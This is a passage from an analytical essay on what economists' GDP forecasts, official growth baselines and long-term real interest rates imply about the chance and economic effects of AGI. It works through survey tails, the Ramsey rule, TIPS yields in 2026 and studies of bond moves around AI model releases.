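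The mean growth rate is 3.4%, but the median is 2%, because more than half of the probability is on 2% growth. This forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance, yet her median is the same as if she thought AGI was impossible. It would stay at 2% if she raised the chance of AGI to 49%, and would jump to 3.5% at 51%. Because growth compounds, the tail affects expected output even more than it affects expected growth. Expected output after twenty years is 3.5 times today's, equivalent to steady growth of 6.5% a year. More than half of that expected output comes from the outcome with a 5% chance.

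Asking for a range may not reveal such a tail. Karger and colleagues asked for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. This forecaster would answer 2%, 2% and 3.5%, which leaves out the possibility of 20% growth. The researchers then fitted a normal distribution (a bell curve) to each person's growth forecasts. For someone who gives a median of 2.5% and a 90th percentile of 5%, 20% growth is about nine standard deviations above the median, so the curve gives it effectively no chance. A low 90th percentile is good evidence that an economist thinks fast growth has less than a 10% chance, but it doesn't show whether they think the chance is 5% or one in a million.

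This helps explain how economists can forecast ordinary growth and also issue dramatic warnings. In July 2026, a group of economists released a joint statement saying that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Fortune, 2026). An economist who gave such a transformation a 10% chance could sign the statement and still report a median growth forecast of 2.5%.

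Taking the median across forecasters removes a second kind of tail, the views of people who disagree with everyone else. Bayesian Investor expects growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11% and a 90th percentile of 85%. These are his answers to LEAP's equivalent questions, which he reports because he kept no record of his answers to the economists' survey. If his answer there was the same, it raised the mean of the 35 superforecasters who answered the growth question by about 0.8 percentage points, but affected their median no more than any other above-median answer would have.

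He gives rapid progress by 2030 a 49% chance, almost four times the superforecasters' average. His main argument is that human-level AI would have the same effect as very rapid population growth. He thinks the limit on growth would then be how fast factories can build robots, and that manufacturing can expand much faster than 20% a year.

That argument supports a substantial chance of fast growth, but his forecast is weaker than his objections to the survey's method because the low end of his range is too high. Growth of 32% a year for twenty years would multiply output about 260-fold, and even 11% a year would multiply it eightfold. A 10th percentile of 11% leaves only one chance in ten for everything that could prevent an eightfold rise, including late AGI, war, strict regulation and tasks that stay hard to automate. That forecast requires near certainty about both AGI's arrival and its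 effects, but defensible estimates of the chance of AGI by 2050 range from about 35% to 70%.

### Trend growth as an outside view

An outside view of GDP bases forecasts on how economies have grown before, not on AI's abilities. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, provides a simple version. American GDP per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity, engines and computers. People considered those technologies at least as important then as AI is considered now, yet none moved growth far from the trend for long.

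Forecasting total GDP from this trend requires adding population growth. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056 (May 2026)* (2026) projects that the population will rise from 343.5 million to 371.5 million over thirty years, or about 0.26% a year. With that added, the long-run trend implies GDP growth of about 2.2% a year over the period, and closer to 2% towards the end, when the population hardly grows. The economists' forecast of 2.5% for the late 2040s is only about half a point higher.

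Statistical models can replace the single line with a range. The economists Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson estimated such a model from the long-run growth of GDP per person in more than a hundred countries. This kind of model can allow for long slumps and for poor countries catching up with rich ones, because both have happened often. It cannot directly estimate the chance of AGI, because no country in the data has had it.

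The trend is good evidence that an important new technology usually keeps growth going instead of accelerating it. It is weaker evidence about AGI, and it also depends on starting in 1870. The growth rate has looked roughly constant since then, but it has risen over thousands of years, as Hanson and Roodman stress.

Even forecasters who rely only on history shouldn't rule out a lasting break from the steady growth trend. If each of the 154 years from 1871 to 2024 counts as a failed trial, Laplace's rule gives a 14% chance of such a break by 2050. Davidson's more cautious first-trial probability of 1/300 gives about 5%. Both figures are rough and have the same weaknesses as Davidson's estimates for AGI.

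### Official baselines and published AI scenarios

Most official forecasts of GDP growth for the next few years are close together. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5% for 2025 to 2029 with nine other forecasts. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, including those of the CBO, the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD. The ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%. For the late 2040s they found only two comparable projections, 1.3% from the CBO and 1.6% from the OECD.

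The long-run projections are below the historical trend, mainly because the population is ageing. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection, growth also slows, from 2.2% in 2026 to 1.1% in 2056, as a smaller share of people work. An ageing workforce is a good reason to expect slower growth as long as the economy needs human workers, but it would matter much less after AGI. These projections therefore depend heavily on AGI not arriving, or not having much effect, before mid-century.

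CBO (2026) expects potential output, the amount the economy can sustainably produce, to grow by 2.1% a year until 2030 and 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036. It expects wider use of generative AI to help speed up productivity growth, but slow growth in the number of workers to offset this. AEI, a Washington think tank, puts AI's contribution to the CBO's forecast at 0.1 percentage points. AEI also reports that the administration expects growth of 3.0%.

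That 0.1 sets a limit on the chance of AGI that the CBO's forecast could contain, if the forecast is a mean. Without the AI contribution, growth would be about 1.7% a year. If AGI raised it to 3.5% throughout the period, and the whole contribution came from the chance of that happening, the chance would be

0.1 / (3.5 − 1.7) ≈ 6%

If AGI raised growth to 20%, the implied probability of AGI would be about 0.5%. The probability actually built into the forecast must be smaller, since the CBO attributes the gain to the spread of generative AI. But this calculation doesn't apply if the baseline is a central case, such as a median. The CBO's forecasters could then believe AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2036 without changing their forecast.

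Most published AI scenarios also leave AGI out. Wynne and Derr chart four paths for GDP per person up to 2050. One continues the trend, and another adds 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth for a decade. In the other two, machines surpass human intelligence (a "singularity"), and either output soars or humanity dies out. Wynne and Derr see little evidence for putting much weight on either extreme but give no probabilities.

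Their chart shows nothing between a small boost and the end of scarcity, although most economists' forecasts for advanced AI fall in that gap. Their boost of 0.3 percentage points a year is the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that had a median of 1.5. Over ten years, 0.3 points would raise GDP per person about 3% above the trend, while 1.5 points would raise it 16%.

The table compares these forecasts with others from Cunningham's collection.

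| Forecast | What AI it assumes | Effect on yearly growth | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | Wider use of generative AI | 0.1 points | None stated; below 6% if the forecast is a mean |
| Penn Wharton, to 2035 | Generative AI that eventually takes over 23% of exposed tasks | 0.15 points | None stated |
| IMF study of Europe | AI that takes over 23% of exposed tasks | 0.2 points | None stated |
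| Wynne and Derr, middle scenario | A modest boost for ten years | 0.3 points | None stated; little weight on a singularity |
| OECD study, most exposed countries | AI that helps with tasks, mostly in services such as finance | 0.4 to 1.3 points | None stated |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Generative AI in wide use, without robots | About 1.5 points | None stated |
| Korinek and Suh | AI that can do every task within 20 years | Growth of about 18% | Assumed to be 100% |

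A few rows give effects on productivity rather than GDP, so small differences between rows mean little. The last row, Korinek and Suh's 18%, differs greatly from the others. It is growth if AGI arrives, whereas the other figures are closer to growth if it doesn't, so averaging the whole table would give a meaningless number. To get one forecast, a reader has to choose a figure of each kind and weight them by the chance of AGI.

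Assuming 2% growth without AGI and LEAP's 40% chance of AGI by 2050, mean growth is 2.6% if AGI raises growth to the economists' 3.5%, and 8.4% if it raises growth to 18%. Raising the chance of AGI to 60% would add 0.3 percentage points in the first case and 3.2 in the second. The 2.6% and 8.4% figures are too high for the late 2040s, because AGI that arrives in 2049 would have no time to affect growth in those years. LEAP's experts imply a chance of about 20% that AGI arrives by 2039, and arrival by then would leave firms roughly a decade to adopt it. Using that chance instead, mean growth is 2.3% in the first case and 5.2% in the second.

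## What interest rates imply about AGI

Investors in long-term bonds lose money if they misjudge the coming decades. In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that bond prices therefore reflect investors' expectations about transformative AI. If investors expected it soon, long-term real interest rates (interest after inflation) would be high. Real rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low at the time, so either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

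*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) calls forecasting AGI from interest rates an outside view, because it requires no knowledge of how AI works. The method defers to investors, so it is only as good as their information. The paper also defines transformative AI narrowly, as AI that either pushes world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction, and AGI could exist without doing either.

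### Why fast growth and catastrophe both raise rates

Suppose a woman can lend money for T years at a real rate r. Each unit of consumption that she gives up now becomes e^(rT) units later. She keeps lending until one more unit would cost her as much satisfaction today as it brings her in the future:

u′(C₀) = e^(−ρT) × e^(rT) × u′(C_T)

C₀ and C_T are her consumption now and in T years, and u′ is the satisfaction from one extra unit. The symbol ρ stands for impatience, the yearly rate at which she discounts the future, including the risk that she won't be alive. Economists usually assume that u′(C) = C^(−θ), where θ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as she gets richer. If θ is 1, doubling her consumption halves the value of an extra unit. When consumption grows at a rate g, C_T equals C₀e^(gT), and the equation reduces to

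1 = e^((r − ρ − θg)T), so r = ρ + θg

Under the Ramsey rule, the real interest rate is ρ + θg, where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth rate, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. Lenders want compensation for waiting and for being repaid when they are richer and need the money less. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. At 30% growth, people would be almost 14 times as rich in ten years, so few would save at ordinary rates.

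The risk of catastrophe raises interest rates through ρ, the rate at which people discount the future. If there is a 2% chance each year that humanity dies out, lenders want roughly two extra percentage points of interest, because they may not be alive to be repaid. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either abundance or extinction.

Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth would raise future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them. The company that builds transformative AI might also be privately held, or a government might take its profits.

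### How closely rates follow growth

Chow and colleagues tested the link using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, ten-year real rates rose by an average of 0.53 points, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. If that average held at extreme growth rates, 30% growth would add about 15 points to interest rates, half as much as in the example above.

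These results contradict some earlier studies, which Chow and colleagues criticise for estimating expected inflation from past inflation. But changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The results are also correlations, and a patent-based test of causation was unfinished in the 2023 draft. Chow and colleagues argue that the effect of transformative AI would be large enough to outweigh all other influences, which is plausible for growth of 30% but not for growth of 3.5%.

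The evidence on how the prospect of catastrophe affects saving comes from individuals whose own life expectancy changed. People in Malawi saved more when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The prospect of extinction might reduce saving even more, since people who expect to die young may still save for their children.

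At the end of 2022, the ten-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. Given that rate, Chow and colleagues' simplest regression predicted average growth of 2.6% over the next decade. They warned readers not to take that number seriously, but they considered growth that low incompatible with growth-boosting transformative AI arriving within ten years.

### Reading a probability off a yield

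A low yield shows that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but they could still give it a substantial chance. When growth is uncertain, the price of a bond that pays one unit in T years is an average over the possible outcomes:

price = sum over outcomes of (chance × e^(−(ρ + θg)T)), and yield = −ln(price)/T

With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and a 30-year bond, the invented forecast from the discussion of GDP works out as follows.

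| Growth a year | Chance | Bond's price if this growth were certain | Contribution to the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 0.407 | 0.244 |
| 3.5% | 35% | 0.259 | 0.091 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.335** |

A price of 0.335 means a yield of about 3.65%. If growth were certain to be 2%, the yield would be 3%. If it were certain to be 3.4%, the forecast's mean, the yield would be 4.4%. The yield is below 4.4% because the bond is most valuable in the slow-growth outcomes, where its owner is poorest. Those outcomes account for nearly all of the price, so changing the 20% growth rate to 200% would hardly affect the yield.

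For a bondholder, a chance of explosive growth is much like a chance that the bond will be worthless. If that chance is p over the bond's term of T years, it raises the yield by at most −ln(1 − p)/T.

| Chance that the bond becomes worthless before it matures | Extra yield, 10-year bond | Extra yield, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
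| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

A 50% chance of explosive growth or extinction within thirty years would add only 2.3 points to a 30-year yield. AGI with modest effects would add less. If investors gave a 40% chance of 3.5% growth and a 60% chance of 2%, the yield would be 3.5%, half a point above its level without AGI. A 15% chance of explosive growth would produce the same yield. As with GDP forecasts, a reader can't infer a probability of AGI from the yield without knowing how much growth investors expect from AGI.

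### Real yields in late 2026

Long-term real interest rates are no longer low. The yield on 30-year US Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, rose from −0.6% at the end of 2021 to 2.91% in July 2026 (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*). By 23 November it was 3.19%, and the ten-year yield was 2.78%, about a percentage point higher than a year earlier (*US-Anleihen*, 2026, a German market report). An auction of ten-year TIPS that month produced the highest real yield since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026). But the ten-year yield reached 4.41% in January 2000, when presumably few investors expected AGI.

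The Ramsey rule can't turn the 3.19% yield into a usable probability of AGI, because the result depends on impatience (ρ), which nobody can measure precisely enough. With θ at 1 and ρ at 1%, the long-run American trend of 1.9% growth per person would by itself give a yield of 2.9%, and the remaining 0.3 points could reflect an 8% chance that the bond will be worthless by 2056. If ρ is 0.5%, the chance is 21%. If ρ is 1.5%, trend growth accounts for the whole yield, with nothing left to attribute to AGI.

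Looking at the change in yields avoids this problem if impatience stays the same. The ten-year real yield has risen by about 1.2 percentage points since the end of 2022. If the whole rise reflected a new risk of extinction, that risk would be about 11% over ten years.

Other causes probably explain much of the rise. Richter attributes the −0.6% to the Federal Reserve's heavy purchases of TIPS during the pandemic, and the later increases to fear of inflation and the growing supply of government debt. TIPS protect their owners from inflation, but not from the higher interest rates that the Federal Reserve uses to fight it. Another report in the German series, *US-Anleihen* (2026), cites expected rate rises as the cause of a jump in the ten-year real yield from 2.66% to 2.91% within four trading days in November, a week when expected inflation barely moved.

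Borrowing by AI companies is also pushing rates up. Asianet Newsable's *US 10-Year Treasury Yield Soars To 24-Year High* lists corporate debt from the AI boom among the causes of September's rise in ordinary Treasury yields, alongside inflation and expensive oil. It adds that Barclays reportedly thinks investors have yet to allow for sustained productivity growth. A company that borrows to build a data centre competes for savings today, which can raise rates even if no lender expects explosive growth.

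Capital spending may be a better guide than interest rates to what technology companies believe about AGI. The five largest American companies in the sector spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their spending.

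Comparing the ten-year and 30-year yields removes some of the influence of current Federal Reserve policy. Together they imply a real rate for 2036 to 2056 of roughly

(30 × 3.19 − 10 × 2.78) / 20 ≈ 3.4%

In the bond example, investors certain of 20% growth in those years would demand a 21% rate. A rate of 3.4% rules out that certainty but is compatible with a sizeable chance of AGI.

### What yields do when companies release AI models

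In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that long-term Treasury yields fall when companies release better AI models. Yields should rise if these releases make investors expect faster growth. The paper's July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release.

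Many other events move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many kinds of bond. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which is much weaker evidence.

They then split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward, but not around the other 13. This suggests that investors respond to AI progress and not just to publicity, though it doesn't explain why yields fall.

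In the simplest version of the theory, lower yields mean investors expect slower growth in consumption, or think extinction or limitless abundance has become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of such an outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly probability. For the probability to fall that far, investors in 2022 must have put the chance of extinction or limitless abundance within thirty years at around 60%. Neither change is believable, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

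One possible explanation for lower rates is that AI's gains go mainly to wealthy people, who save more of their income. Another is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, but the cost of insuring against an American default hardly changed around the time of the releases, which counts against this explanation. The investment firm PIMCO, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, still thinks that AI may lower real rates for some years because people save more out of caution and expect the government's finances to improve, even if it raises growth in the long run.

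In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added open models, which anyone can download and modify, to the analysis. Long-term yields rose around releases of open models and fell around releases of closed ones, so AI's total effect on yields may be smaller than Andrews and Farboodi's sample suggests. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but yields alone are not enough to confirm this.

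### Uninformed investors

The efficient-market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices reflect all available information, because anyone who knows better can profit by trading. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a reply on the EA Forum, argues that this mechanism fails for transformative AI because a bet on short timelines ties up an investor's money until she is dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. On this view, she does better to spend more now, but no individual can spend enough to move interest rates. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a companion post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, adds that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%.

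Chow and colleagues allowed for market inefficiency from the start. They also reply that ordinary savers needn't foresee AGI, as long as financial traders do. A trader can profit before AGI arrives. If the real yield on a bond with a single payment in thirty years rose from 3.2% to 4.2%, its price would fall by 26%, and a trader who had bet against it would profit as soon as other investors changed their minds. But the trader has to guess when that will happen and may run out of money first. The objection is therefore strongest for a sudden event that few investors see coming.

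### Savers who don't share the gains

The g in the Ramsey rule is growth in the consumption of the people whose saving sets the interest rate, which may differ from growth in GDP. Suppose those people live on wages and expect AI to shrink their consumption by 1% a year. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, they would lend at a real rate of zero, however fast the economy grew. Blockworks describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls almost to zero, because workers without access to riskier investments save heavily against the loss of their wages. In another of his papers, rates rise because people compete to own a share of AI.

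Chow and colleagues reply that in standard models with unequal risks, faster growth still raises rates, though from a lower starting point. But they concede that rates could fall if a change makes people richer in some outcomes and poorer in others. AGI could easily be such a change, since it replaces labour and most people live by working. This objection is more damaging than the one about ignorance, because it applies even if every investor forecasts AGI accurately.

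Growth also might not make extra money less valuable to people. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI led to treatments for ageing that nobody can buy today, people might save for them even if they expected to be rich. Chow and colleagues accept that the link between growth and rates could break if there were enough new goods, or if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours. They point out that expected extinction would still raise rates in both cases. But traders have less reason to bet on extinction than on any other outcome, because they would not be alive to collect.
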